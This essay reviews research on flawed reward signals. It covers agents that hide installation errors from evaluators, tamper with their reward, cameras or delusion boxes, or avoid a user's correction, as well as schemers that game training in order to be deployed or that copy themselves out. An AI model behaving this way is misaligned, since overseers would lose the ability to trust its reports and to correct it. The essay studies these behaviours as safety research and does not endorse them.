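Even when nothing is hidden, a related problem arises if the data depend only on averages. Suppose a machine drops a real or a wax apricot with equal probability, and a learner infers people's values from how they use it. People decide whether to press the lever based only on the average value of what comes out, so the learner can't determine the value of each kind of apricot separately. If the machine later drops wax nine times out of ten, the learner can't determine whether pressing the lever is still worthwhile. Skalse and colleagues proved a general version of this for any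 data that depend only on how good each action is on average. If an action's consequences change after training, then for any value, some reward function fits the old data and gives the action that value.

### Hidden errors in a software installation

Lang and colleagues tested their theory on two small simulated tasks in which an agent installs software and the evaluator sees only a log. In one, the agent installs graphics drivers and can then try to install CUDA, a package for running calculations on graphics cards. The drivers are worth 1, a successful CUDA installation adds 10, and a failed one subtracts 5. The agent can also run the CUDA installation with an option that discards error messages. If the installation then fails, the evaluator would want to subtract a further r, but the log is the same as if the agent had stopped after the drivers. An evaluator who sees this log assigns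 probability p_hide to a hidden failure.

Suppose CUDA installs successfully half the time, r is 1 and p_hide is 50%. The paper's formulas then give:

| What the agent does after installing the drivers | True average return (J) | How it looks (J_obs) |
|---|---|---|
| Stops | 1 | −2 |
| Tries CUDA and logs any error | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Tries CUDA and discards any error | 3 | 4.5 |

A logged failure has a total value of 1 − 5 = −4. A concealed failure is actually worth −5, but the evaluator averages that with the 1 they would give for stopping and gets −2. Discarding errors therefore looks best, so RLHF selects it, a case of deceptive inflation. In general, discarding errors looks better than logging them whenever p_hide, the evaluator's probability that a silent log hides a failure, is below 5/(5 + r). With r at 1, that probability would have to exceed 83% for logging to look better.

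An evaluator can also be too suspicious. If installing CUDA succeeds only 10% of the time, the agent should stop after the drivers. But an evaluator who is 90% sure that a log with no mention of CUDA hides a failure values that log at −4.4 and an attempt with honest logging at −2.5. In this error, called overjustification, RLHF selects the attempt, which will probably fail, because its log shows that the agent is hiding nothing.

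In the other task, the agent installs the programming language Python and may then add NumPy, a numerical library. By default, a successful NumPy installation prints nothing, while a verbose option prints a long log that the evaluator dislikes. The best policy is to install NumPy quietly. With a 50% chance of success and a penalty of 1 for the long log, the policy RLHF selects depends on how likely the evaluator thinks it is that silence means success. Above 30%, RLHF selects an agent that stops after Python and lets the evaluator assume that NumPy was installed too. Below 30%, it selects the verbose installation.

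The researchers then trained a reward model on the choices of a simulated evaluator, both in the standard way and with the evaluator's beliefs built in:

| Task and chance of success | Evaluator's belief about a silent log | Standard RLHF | RLHF that models the evaluator | Best policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUDA, 50% | 50% that it hides a failure | discards errors | discards errors | logs errors |
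| CUDA, 10% | 90% that it hides a failure | tries and logs errors | stops after drivers | stops after drivers |
| NumPy, 50% | 90% that NumPy installed | stops after Python | installs quietly | installs quietly |
| NumPy, 50% | 10% that NumPy installed | installs verbosely | installs quietly | installs quietly |

Modelling the evaluator led to the best policy in three of the four cases, while standard RLHF did so in none. Each result was the same in all ten training runs. The theorem predicts the NumPy successes, because the ambiguity in that task contains only zero. The CUDA task has a nonzero ambiguity because a successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the agent discarded errors. Feedback therefore determines only an average of the values of these two kinds of success, and a learner can fit the data while placing a huge value on success with errors discarded. The successful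 CUDA case had the same ambiguity, and Lang and colleagues attributed its result to luck.

Modelling the evaluator therefore solves only part of the problem. If several return functions still fit the feedback, the learner can pick one that leads to worse behaviour than standard RLHF would. A further theorem shows that when no such ambiguity remains, small errors in the assumed beliefs cause only small errors in the inferred returns. But the simulated evaluator's beliefs were known exactly, whereas real people don't have a probability for every possible state of a computer.

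*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) develops a more practical version, in which the evaluator has beliefs about features of the agent's behaviour instead of complete trajectories. In the simplest case, it recommends training the reward model only on what the evaluator saw. A reward model trained on the full record might learn that discarded errors are good, when the evaluator approved only because they did not know about them. Leaving out what the evaluator did not see prevents the reward model from learning the wrong lesson from their approval, but it cannot supply a preference that their choices never expressed. *RLHS* (2025) addresses the separate problem that people may also mispredict what will follow from an interaction.

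### Inferring values without assuming rationality

If developers don't know an evaluator's beliefs and biases, they can't infer both those and the evaluator's values from behaviour alone, as Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) showed in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*.

A person can be modelled as a reward function R and a planner p, which turns a reward function into behaviour and contains all of the person's rationality and irrationality. The observed policy is π = p(R). For any policy π and any reward function R, some planner produces π from R. This is proved by the planner that produces π whatever the reward function is.

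Suppose a person always chooses real apricots over wax ones. They may like real apricots and choose well, hate real apricots and choose as badly as possible, or have no preferences and take real apricots out of habit. Watching the person in more situations would not show which explanation is right, because each can fit everything the person would ever do.

Preferring the simplest explanation of a person's behaviour, as scientists normally would, can favour a wrong account of what the person wants. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description. Once a program can reproduce the person's behaviour, adding that they want nothing takes almost no extra code. A sensible explanation takes more, because it has to record which behaviour was a mistake and how large the mistake was, such as how far an irrelevant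 number shifts the price somebody will pay for chocolate. Reversing the signs of both planner and reward also takes very little code, so simplicity can't distinguish a person's values from their opposite.

Armstrong and Mindermann prove the result about reversed values, given a reasonable programming language. They conjecture that sensible explanations are much more complex, and support this with evidence about the variety of human biases and of people's judgments about what is rational. They do not conclude that learning values is hopeless. People often agree about what others want, so they must share assumptions beyond simplicity. An AI would need some of these "normative assumptions" too, such as that people do not systematically choose what they like least.

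Developers face the same problem when they try to infer an AI's goal from its behaviour. *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) considers tests that cover finitely many situations and an AI that can detect signs that it is being tested. If two hypotheses about the AI predict the same behaviour in every test but different behaviour elsewhere, the tests can't distinguish them. This theorem follows almost directly from its assumptions, and the paper presents it as an illustration. Experiments are needed to find out how often training produces such an AI.

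### Corrupted rewards

So far the errors have come from a person's limited view, but faulty sensors, software bugs or tampering can also corrupt the reward. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) covers all of these in one model. Each state has a true reward between 0 and 1, and a corruption function turns it into the reward the agent observes. In one example, a household robot finds that standing in the shower short-circuits its sensor and gives it the maximum reward.

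Without assumptions about the corruption, the robot can learn nothing about the true reward. Every possible world has a mirror world in which each state's true reward is 1 minus its original value, but the corruption makes the observed rewards the same. The robot has the same experiences in both worlds, so it behaves the same way. Its true rewards in the two worlds add up to 1 per step, so the more it earns in one, the less it earns in the other. A policy's regret is its shortfall against an agent that knows the true rewards. Any policy's worst-case regret is therefore at least half that of the worst possible policy.

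Everitt and colleagues proved that an agent that aims at the true reward, and treats the observed reward only as evidence, can still do as badly as one that maximizes observed reward. This holds even when only a few states are corrupt, the agent can never get trapped, and many states have high reward. With ten states that might be corrupt, both agents can lose 0.9 per step out of a possible 1. The agent that aims at the true reward settles on the state that looks best given its evidence, and that state may be the shower. So even an agent built to have a goal about the world needs evidence that distinguishes the shower from a good state.

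Learning becomes possible again when the robot gets information about a state from outside that state. An ordinary reinforcement learner gets information about the reward for standing in the shower only while it stands there, where its sensor is broken. Suppose the robot also receives reports about the shower from other places, and at most q places give false reports. It can then learn a state's true reward by majority vote if it receives reports about that state from more than 2q places, or from a single report if the report comes from a place known to be safe. If either condition holds for every state, and the robot can always get from one state to another, it learns the whole reward function in a finite expected time.

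Everitt and colleagues compare several sources of data by this standard. Ordinary reward fails if there is any corruption. Watching how a person who knows the true reward acts helps somewhat, but mostly reveals the value of nearby states. Stories can describe any state from almost anywhere, and people can carefully evaluate states in the laboratory, where the sensors work. Everitt and colleagues think stories and careful human evaluation could realistically solve the problem of faulty sensors.

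Their solution does not extend to a perfect wax apricot. The majority vote works because a broken sensor affects only reports made from one place. A good imitation fools people everywhere, so all the reports would agree and be wrong. The safe place would have to be one where somebody bites the fruit, and that adds taste to the training signal.

Where no better data are available, the agent can limit the damage by optimizing less hard. A *quantilizing* agent picks at random among the states whose observed reward exceeds a threshold, instead of going to the state with the highest observed reward. Its average regret is at most about 0.06 if no more than 0.1% of states are corrupt, high-reward states are plentiful, and the agent can stay in any state it chooses. Quantilizing helps only if corrupt states are rare among those above the threshold.

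### From the data to the network

When several goals fit the feedback equally well, the learner's inductive biases, its tendencies to learn some patterns before others, determine which one it learns. In a neural network, these biases come from its design, its earlier training and the order of its data. Lang and colleagues' impossibility result is that no algorithm can identify the true return function without further assumptions or inductive biases. The theorem counts the goals that fit the feedback, which always include the intended one, but it does not give the probability that a network will learn the intended goal.

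*Epistemic Observability in Language Models* (2026) contains a computer-checked proof that identical observations by the supervisor lead to identical updates. It then concludes informally that no learning algorithm could learn to tell grounded answers from fabricated ones using feedback based on those observations. The theorem is right, but the conclusion doesn't follow from it alone. Identical updates produce the same policy, but that policy can still behave differently in two states of the world if the model has access to something that the supervisor lacks. For example, an agent with a pressure sensor can serve only real apricots even though training never rewarded it for doing so.

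Whether the feedback is incomplete or wrong makes a large difference. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) proves a theorem about each case, for an agent that answers an evaluator's questions. If the evaluator makes mistakes during training that follow a learnable pattern, every robustly capable agent will report what the evaluator believes instead of what is true. The mistakes are distinguishing cases, and the true answer scores worse in each of them. If the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere, reporting the truth and reporting what the evaluator would believe both fit the training data perfectly. For this case, the theorem establishes only a risk that the agent learns to report what the evaluator would believe.

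Inductive biases can therefore help most when the evaluator is right about everything in training and the hard cases come later. If real apricots sometimes roll off the plate during training, the training signal already rewards wax fruit over real fruit, and the biases have to work against it. A theorem about feedback can't establish how strong these biases are or which goals they lead to. Researchers have trained agents on data that fit two goals equally well, and some of those agents learned the wrong one.

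## Theory: agents whose goals refer to their own model of the world

A designer who could write a goal directly into an agent, rather than instil it through feedback, would still have to decide what the goal depends on. The goal could depend on the agent's inputs, or on the state of the world as the agent infers it from everything it has seen and done. Theorists have worked out what the second option would change for idealized agents that learn and plan perfectly.

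### The delusion box

Most of this work builds on AIXI, a theoretical agent defined to maximize reward. As *From AGI to ASI* (2026) explains, AIXI treats every computable environment as a hypothesis, initially gives simpler ones a higher probability, and plans with the mixture of hypotheses as its world model. No computer can run AIXI, but researchers can often prove or argue what such an agent would do with a given goal.

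In 2011, Ring and Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, gave agents of this kind a "delusion box". Everything the environment sends passes through the box before it reaches the agent, and each action can include a program for the box to run. In the apricot example, the box might be a screen in front of the camera on which the agent can show any picture. Ring and Orseau considered four agents that differ in what they value:

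| Agent | What it values | What it does with the box |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement-learning | Reward, which arrives with its observations | Sets the reward to its maximum |
| Goal-seeking | Reaching a goal defined on its observations, the sooner the better | Produces the shortest sequence of observations that counts as success |
| Prediction-seeking | Predicting its next observation | Produces something predictable |
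| Knowledge-seeking | Observations that rule out many hypotheses | Avoids using it consistently |

Let p be the probability the reinforcement-learning agent assigns to the box existing, and r̄ the average reward it expects without using the box if the box exists. The maximum reward is 1. The agent's expected reward per step is at least p if it uses the box and at most p·r̄ + (1 − p) if it doesn't, so it uses the box once p exceeds 1/(2 − r̄). If r̄ is 0.5, the agent has to be 67% sure that the box exists, and if r̄ is 0.9, 91% sure. An agent that has explored its surroundings can become sure enough to use the box.

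The goal-seeking agent matters most here because it pursues a goal its designer wrote down, not reward. But that goal refers only to observations, so the agent uses the box to show itself a picture of an apricot. The knowledge-seeking agent doesn't use the box, because it can't learn about the environment from observations it made up, but an agent that seeks knowledge is little help to someone who wants real fruit.

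Ring and Orseau then let the environment rewrite the agent's code. In a simple version of this setting, the reinforcement-learning agent has the same best policy as an agent whose only task is to keep its code intact. This is because once the box supplies a constant reward of 1, only a change to the code can lower the agent's reward.

### Utility computed from a model

Hibbard (2011), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, proposed a remedy based on how he thinks about his dogs. He can't see them, but he is confident they are resting in the kitchen. He cares about their happiness and judges it from his mental model of them. A film about happy dogs would not change that judgment, because he knows films are make-believe.

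His agent computes utility in two steps. It first finds the model q that best explains its history h of actions and observations, with a preference for short models. It then computes

u(h) = Σ_z P(z | h, q) · u_q(h, z)

Here z is a possible history of the model's hidden states, P(z | h, q) is its probability given what the agent has seen and done, and u_q(h, z) is the utility of that history. Suppose the utility is 1 if there is a real apricot on the plate and 0 otherwise. If the agent gets a clear view of the fruit and is 95% sure that it is real, the formula gives 0.95. If the agent instead tapes a photograph of an apricot over the lens, the view may be just as convincing, but the record of what the agent has done includes the taping. The probability of a real apricot therefore stays the same as before the taping, and so does the value the formula gives.

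The same reasoning covers some imitations that look identical to the real thing on any camera. An agent that has poured wax into a mould knows that it is putting wax on the plate. This is why Hibbard insists that utility depend on the agent's actions as well as its observations.

His own argument against self-deception relies on the value of information. In one example, the environment has three hidden yes-or-no variables that run through a fixed cycle of seven states, with a 1% chance of a disruption at each step. The agent sees two of the variables and earns a reward of 1 whenever its action matches the third. It can also overwrite what it sees. When it stops after a few steps of overwriting, the observations usually resume at the right place in the cycle, so the position in the cycle must be stored somewhere other than in the observations. The agent learns a model with hidden variables,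 which predicts that overwriting the observations would make the agent's guesses worse. In another example, an agent earns 0.875 per step over the long run if it keeps watching and 0.5 if it deludes itself.

Hibbard acknowledges that these examples don't prove the result for a broad class of agents. They are also favourable cases, because the agent has to guess a variable that it can't influence, which depends mostly on accurate observation. In a deterministic world that the agent already understands, further observation would have no value. An apricot agent would then have no need to keep the lens clear, but it still wouldn't gain by covering it. The more general reason for an agent not to delude itself is therefore that it doesn't count a faked success as a real one, provided that the model it uses to judge the fake recognises it as fake.

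### Tampering with the reward and with its inputs

A model-based agent could still cheat by changing the utility function or the model. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, studied such possibilities with causal diagrams, in which arrows run from causes to effects. An agent can have a reason to influence something only if it lies on a path of arrows from one of the agent's actions to its reward. For an agent that works for reward from a camera, there are three such paths:

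- action → plate → picture → reward
- action → reward function → reward
- action → camera → picture → reward

The reward function is the program that turns pictures into a number. The developer wants the agent to earn reward by acting on the plate, but the agent could also earn it by rewriting the program or taping something over the camera lens.

*Current-reward-function optimization*, which Everitt and colleagues trace to the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber, removes the incentive to rewrite the program. Let Θₜ be the reward function installed at time t. An ordinary agent planning at time k maximizes the sum of R(Sₜ; Θₜ), scoring each future state Sₜ with the function installed at that future time. The modified agent maximizes the sum of R(Sₜ; Θₖ), scoring every future state with the one installed at time k. Installing a function that always returns 1 would not raise this sum, so the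 arrow from later reward functions to the reward disappears.

This can make an agent too protective of its reward function. In one of the paper's examples, a user wants diamonds, but the initial function rewards rocks by mistake. The user will correct it if the agent passes by, and the agent can also change the function's settings. An ordinary agent changes them so that both rocks and diamonds earn reward, then collects both. A modified agent that foresees how a correction would change its later behaviour avoids the user and collects rocks. Another modified agent plans as if its current function would govern all its later actions, so it has no reason to avoid the user or change the settings. It meets the user, accepts the correction and collects diamonds.

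These results hold only if the reward function affects the world solely through the agent's actions and scores states of the world regardless of which function is installed later. For the agent that foresees corrections, the function must also carry no information about what will happen next. Everitt and colleagues point out that each condition can fail. For example, an agent might change its reward function to convince others that it will cooperate.

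Even if they all hold, the agent still has a reason to tape a photograph of an apricot over the camera lens, because the current reward function would give the resulting picture a high score. Everitt and colleagues therefore combine the method with Hibbard's idea and apply the reward function to the agent's beliefs about the state. They also have the agent judge its plans by its current model, which removes the incentive to corrupt the model so that it represents apricots everywhere.

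A reward function defined on the agent's beliefs must interpret them correctly, or the agent may seek out beliefs that the function misinterprets. Model-based utility lets a goal depend on all of the agent's evidence, including evidence that never reached the grader, but the agent's beliefs can't contain more information than its history. If nothing the agent has seen or done bears on whether a fruit is wax, a goal about real apricots gives it no reason to treat that fruit differently from any other.

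### Would the agent conclude that reward is the goal?

Instead of specifying the variable, a designer could give the agent rewards and let it infer what they are for. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) argue in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* that a sufficiently advanced agent would reach the wrong conclusion. A large reward might mean that something in the world satisfied the developer or that sending the reward did, and no observation can refute the second explanation.

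The Conversation's *The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback* illustrates the argument with a magic box that displays how good the world is, as a number from 0 to 1. A camera reads the number and passes it to the agent as its reward. Past rewards have matched both the number on the box and the number the camera read. To find out which one determines its reward, the agent puts a piece of paper with a different number in front of the camera. Its reward matches the paper, which rules out the number on the box. From then on the agent tries to keep a 1 in front of the camera forever, and it can always use more energy to protect the camera from asteroids or people who might interfere.

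The argument makes several assumptions:

- The agent plans to obtain reward and forms hypotheses about what produces it.
- It has no strong built-in conviction that the box matters and the camera doesn't.
- It tests rival hypotheses when a test puts little reward at risk.
- It can interfere with its own feedback.
- For the outcome to be catastrophic, it must also be able to gain enough power to beat people in a contest for resources.

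A built-in conviction would have to be very strong to prevent the test. Suppose honest work earns a reward of 0.8 per step, and the agent expects 1,000 more steps. If reward follows the camera, discovering this would gain the agent about 0.2 × 1,000 = 200 in reward, while a one-step test would lose it at most 0.8. The test is worthwhile if the agent thinks the probability that reward follows the camera is above 0.4%. With only five steps left, the probability would have to exceed 80%. This is why Cohen and colleagues discuss myopia, or planning only a short way ahead, as a remedy. They also discuss imitating people, quantilizing, avoiding risk and inferring the reward function from human behaviour, and they have concerns about all of these remedies.

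Developers could try to keep the agent away from its feedback, but Everitt and colleagues don't expect isolation or encryption to hold up indefinitely as agents become more capable.

The most disputed assumption is that the agent plans to obtain reward. Turner's essay *Reward is not the optimization target* rejects this assumption for policy-gradient training. In an online discussion of how AI systems generalize, Cohen argued that advanced agents will probably have to test several models of which events lead to reinforcement, because they would otherwise fail at some tasks. That is plausible, but an agent that wants apricots could run the paper test, learn that reward follows the camera, and still go back to fetching fruit. The argument is much stronger for agents like AIXI.

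The paper test doesn't undermine Hibbard's proposal either. It settles what the goal is only for an agent that treats the reward it receives as conclusive about its goal. If an agent's utility already refers to a variable in its model, the number on the paper is only information about the camera. An agent could also treat rewards as evidence of what the user intends. Everitt and colleagues call a version of this *direct learning*. Its weakness, they point out, is that the agent never observes the intended reward, so it can't learn from data how the evidence relates to the intention, including what the evidence looks like after tampering. The designer has to supply that relationship.

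### Finding the apricot in the model

Model-based utility therefore leaves the designer with the pointers problem of specifying which learned variable represents the apricot. The model doesn't exist yet when the designer writes the goal, so Hibbard suggests giving the agent a specification to match against the model once it has learned one. In his seven-state example, the specification is "the environment variable that is not observed". A specification of a person could include a name, a physical description and images. A specification may match nothing in the model, in which case the agent fails or keeps searching, or it may match several things. A set of apricot photographs could match a variable for apricots or one for apricot-like appearances, and an agent that picked the second would knowingly serve wax apricots. Hibbard assumes that a matching algorithm exists, and researchers have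 since tried to locate such variables in real neural networks.

A goal that matches something in an agent's model of the world may stop matching when the agent changes its model. In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, de Blanc (2011) describes an agent that learned classical physics and whose goal is to keep a region at a certain temperature, defined by the movement of atoms. If the agent adopts a quantum model in which atoms are not basic objects, its goal may no longer refer to anything. He calls this an ontological crisis. AIXI avoids such crises because its goal refers only to its inputs, which stay the same whatever model it adopts, but de Blanc rejects that solution because people care about changes in the environment.

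De Blanc's own solution is to translate the agent's utility function, U, from the old model to the new one. A map φ gives each state of the new model a probability distribution over old states, and the agent can value a new state by the average of U under that distribution. To find φ, a program searches for a pair of maps, one in each direction, that let each model reproduce the other's predictions as closely as possible. De Blanc tested this on an agent whose model is a corridor with four positions and whose goal is to stand at the right-hand end. The agent then learns that the corridor has five positions. In the best of ten runs, the program matched each end to the corresponding end and split the new middle position about equally between the two old middle ones, so the agent's goal was still to stand at the right-hand end.

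The agent in this example can see when it is at an end of the corridor, so its observations help determine how the state it cares about is translated. Suppose an agent's old model has a single state for fruit on the plate, which the agent values, and its new model distinguishes real apricots from wax ones that look and behave the same. The closest translation would probably map both to the old state, so the agent would value them equally. De Blanc calls his method ad hoc and says it is impractical for large models.

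Replacing an agent's model can cause trouble even if the old and new models describe the same world. Everitt and colleagues give the example of a model that represents 90% confidence in one state as (0.9, 0.1), and a replacement that represents it as (0.1, 0.9). A reward function written for the original model would encourage the opposite behaviour when used with the replacement. An agent that foresees this may try to keep its old model, even if a better one is available. An agent that plans as if its current model will stay in use has no such incentive, but somebody still has to update its reward function when the model changes.

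Recent work on universal agents has extended the range of goals they can have but has not solved this problem. In *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) replace AIXI's reward with any continuous utility function over histories of actions and observations, and prove that an optimal policy exists. Without continuity, an optimal policy may not exist. For example, if an agent can claim a single prize of 1 − 1/t at any time t, waiting one more step is always better. Some of the agent's hypotheses also stop making predictions after a finite time, so the designer has to decide whether to treat this as the agent's possible death or as ignorance about what comes next.

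These utilities are defined over histories, not hidden states. But for a fixed model, Hibbard's formula converts a utility over hidden states into one over histories by averaging, so the theorem also covers goals that refer to hidden states. For example, the goal could be a discounted sum of the probabilities, at each step, that an apricot is on the plate. However, AIXI's world model is a mixture of infinitely many programs, and the designer would need a rule for finding the apricot in every one. The agent in *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) predicts the returns of its actions without modelling the environment, so such a rule would have no variable to find.

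AIXI also models itself as outside its environment, with a policy that nothing in the environment can overwrite, as *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) explains. Hibbard's proof that an agent will not choose to change its utility function likewise assumes that the environment can't read or alter the agent's program. A real agent's model and utility function would be stored on a physical computer, where the agent's actions or someone else's could change them.

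## Theory: which motives training selects when the signal is flawed

Developers of current AI systems train an agent and find out later what it pursues, rather than writing a goal into its world model. If the grader makes no mistakes during training, the intended goal earns as much reward as any proxy. But real graders make mistakes, and some other goal then earns more reward than the intended one.

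In *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (December 2025), Alex Mallen, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, proposed a way to work out which goals training strengthens. He argues that an AI will tend to have motives that make it behave in ways that cause training to strengthen those motives. He defines a motive as any pattern in the AI's computation that favours actions the AI expects to lead to some outcome. Mallen uses the term to summarise behaviour without making a claim about the mechanism behind it, so even a tendency to close every bracket in code counts as a motive.

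### Placing a motive on the graph

The procedure begins with a causal graph of a training episode. Mallen's example is a coding agent whose reward is the number of tests it passes plus a score from a reward model. In simplified form, the graph contains these paths:

- code → tests passed → reward
- code → reward model's score → reward
- tests passed → reward recorded in the log files
- reward → influence in deployment → later outcomes

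"Influence in deployment" means how much the motive will still affect behaviour once people are using the AI. It does not mean power over people.

The next step is to place a candidate outcome X on the graph, ask what a competent AI pursuing X would do during the episode, and follow the arrows from those actions to influence in deployment. Suppose the AI wants a high number in the log files. If it can edit the log, it can get that number without changing the reward that training uses, so training doesn't strengthen the motive. If it can't, its best option is to pass the tests, which raises both the logged number and the reward, so training strengthens the motive. Whether a motive is fit can depend on what the AI is able to do.

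### The cost of three wrong tests

Suppose the reward is the share of 100 tests that the agent passes, and that 3 of the tests are wrong because they reject correct code and accept only code with a particular mistake.

| What the agent wants | What it does about a wrong test | Tests passed |
|---|---|---|
| Correct code | Writes correct code and fails | 97 |
| Passing tests, or reward | Writes whatever the test accepts | 100 |
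| Something that it can only bring about once deployed | Writes whatever the test accepts, so as to be deployed | 100 |
| Correct code, plus a habit of humouring odd tests | Falls back on the habit | 100 |

Only the intended motive loses reward. In Mallen's model, the other motives fall into three families, all of which are maximally fit if the AI is competent and reward alone determines which motives survive.

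*Fitness-seekers* want influence in deployment or something that closely causes it. The best-known example is an AI that wants reward, but Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* (January 2026) describes several others. An AI might care about the reward for the whole episode, or only about the return from its current action onwards. These two motives produce the same behaviour when the only reward comes at the end of the episode, as it usually does for language models. An AI might also want influence in deployment for its own sake. Developers could tell this motive from reward-seeking with an "honest test", in which they credibly offer a high reward for doing something harmful. A reward-seeker would accept, even knowing that developers will then try to train the tendency away, while an influence-seeker would refuse in order to keep its influence.

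*Schemers* want a consequence of having influence in deployment, such as a large number of paperclips in the distant future. They earn reward during training because it gets them deployed. They would give up reward if they found a better way to reach their goal, such as copying themselves out of the developer's computers, and to that extent they are not maximally fit. This does not explain how a goal comes to extend beyond the episode.

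This family can include goals about states that training doesn't observe. In Mallen's model, training can strengthen a goal about distant paperclips even though nobody measures them during training. But it would strengthen a goal about distant staples just as much, so the developer can't control which one the AI gets. The goal could also be a good one. If an agent wants people to have real apricots next year and knows that developers deploy only high scorers, it would serve wax apricots throughout training if those scored better. Mallen grants that developers could aim for a goal of this kind, but he would still worry about an AI that games its training for good ends, because such an AI would resist correction.

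The third family consists of *kludges*, mixtures of narrower motives that together earn the maximum reward. Each motive only has to correlate with reward in the situations that activate it, so it can be a fixed rule or a habit. Mallen cites a model trained by Anthropic's researchers that cared about reward hacking when it wrote code and behaved well in conversation. A kludge's behavior in deployment depends on which motives it contains, and some kludges would behave much as they did in training.

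Developers can make the intended motive fitter by repairing the three tests or changing the instructions. If the prompt asks for code that passes every test, including any that are wrong, an agent that wants to follow instructions also scores 100. If developers do neither, training might change the agent's beliefs instead of its motive. Mallen suggests that an agent that wants to help might come to think that developers like code written to fit a faulty test. Unlike a reward-seeker, it would stop writing such code if somebody convinced it that developers don't like it.

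### How quickly the higher score wins

Mallen's essay has no equations for how motives gain and lose influence during training, but Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, analysed a simple mathematical version. They treat a model as a mixture of fixed policies, where policy i has weight wᵢ and earns average reward rᵢ. Training changes only the weights, through one adjustable parameter ηᵢ for each policy:

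dηᵢ/dt = wᵢ · (rᵢ − r̄)

Here r̄ is the average reward of the mixture, and a softmax function turns the parameters into weights that add up to 1. The theorem is that the weight of every policy that earns less than the maximum reward shrinks to zero. A policy that passes 97 tests therefore eventually disappears if the mixture contains one that passes 100.

The shift toward the test-passer can take a long time. With only these two policies, the log-odds of the test-passer's weight p grow at the rate 2 × 0.03 × p(1 − p). A test-passer that starts with a weight of 1% takes about eight times as long to reach 50% as one that starts with 10%. The time also depends on the size of the grader's error. From the same starting weight, the same shift takes nearly seven times as long with a gap of 3 points as with a gap of 20.

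Barzdukas and colleagues also showed this kind of selection in a small language model, Gemma 3 1B. They first fine-tuned it to answer multiple-choice questions as one of two characters, each about half the time. "Alice" answers correctly when the question is labeled A and refuses when it is labeled B, while "Bob" does the reverse. The researchers then rewarded correct answers on questions labeled A only. The model came to answer always as Alice, and its accuracy rose from 40% to 63% on A and fell from 40% to zero on B, although the questions were the same apart from the label. Because the researchers had trained both policies into the model beforehand, the result shows that reinforcement learning can select between existing dispositions, but not that ordinary training produces dispositions so clearly separated.

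An agent that usually fails at first can learn to work faithfully before it learns to hack. Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* (July 2026) considers an agent that can complete 80% of its tasks faithfully, or use a hack that always scores. Suppose it initially fails 90% of the time, works faithfully 8% of the time and hacks 2% of the time. The average reward is then 0.084, and the formula gives a push of 0.08 × 0.716 ≈ 0.057 towards faithful work and 0.02 × 0.916 ≈ 0.018 towards the hack. Faithful work gains faster because the agent tries it more often. Once the agent rarely fails, the average reward approaches 0.8, so faithful work is no longer much better than average, and the hack becomes the more common behaviour if training goes on long enough.

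The theorem follows the exact average update, but real training works from samples, and an action the model never samples earns no reward. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) trained models that usually used a key and sometimes needed to switch to a hammer. When the switch made up 1 in 232 decisions or fewer, none of 90 runs learned it. Because the key usually worked and kept earning reward, training cut the hammer's small initial probability by a quarter to a half. A coding agent that hardly ever tries to special-case a wrong test may therefore stay at 97. Mallen similarly argues that many current models probably finish training without finding some of the hacks that would have earned reward. But this protection depends on the model not thinking of the hack, and models become more likely to think of it as they learn more about how developers train them.

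### Does varied training favour a general motive?

A kludge can score as well as a reward-seeker on familiar tasks, but Mallen expects it to do worse on new ones. The kludge has no habit for a new kind of task, while a reward-seeker can often work out what to do by considering what the grader would reward. Each new kind of task would then strengthen the general motive. Mallen compares this to language models, which learn general patterns more than they memorise particular texts. One reader replied that language models also memorise a good deal of text, and that larger models memorise a larger share of it.

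*Physics of RL* (March 2026) turns the argument into a toy model. It sorts every episode into one of two types, according to whether the AI reasons about getting reward. In one training environment, let p be the probability that it does, s its average reward when it does, and l its average reward when it relies on local habits instead. The average reward is

p · s + (1 − p) · l

Training can change all three quantities, each through an S-shaped curve like the one for the apricot agent. Differentiation gives a push of p(1 − p)(s − l) on the parameter behind p and (1 − p) · l(1 − l) on the parameter behind l.

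Suppose p is 1%, s is 0.6 and l is 0.3. The push towards reward-seeking is about 0.003, and the push towards better local habits is about 0.21, some 70 times larger. If both have the same learning rate, the local habits improve enough to erase reward-seeking's advantage long before reward-seeking becomes common.

When an AI trains in many environments, what it learns in one can carry over to others. Suppose there are 100 copies of this environment, and that reasoning about reward, and skill at that reasoning, carry over completely while local habits don't carry over at all. The push towards reward-seeking becomes 100 times larger, about 0.3, while the push on each set of local habits stays at 0.21. Reward-seeking can now spread before the habits catch up.

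The main result is that the rarer reward-seeking is at the start, the more environments it needs to win. The relationship is close to a straight line on a log-log plot, and simulations with up to 10,000 varied environments gave the same pattern. So reward-seeking can still win from a low initial probability if training is varied enough. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) reports that training versions of several frontier models reason about their graders unprompted, so the initial probability is not zero in practice.

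These results assume that reasoning about reward helps on average and carries over at least as well as local habits do. The essay calls several of its other assumptions unrealistic, including that getting better at a task by habit does not help an AI that reasons about reward. It proposes testing its model on language models in which researchers can set the initial advantage and measure how much carries over.

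A larger difficulty is that reward-seeking is not the only thing that generalises. One commenter gave arithmetic as an example, and wanting to do what the instructions ask is also useful in nearly every environment. Reward-seeking does better only on the three wrong tests. The argument that training favours it is therefore strongest when many graders make different mistakes. If they all make the same mistake, an honest agent with one bad habit does just as well.

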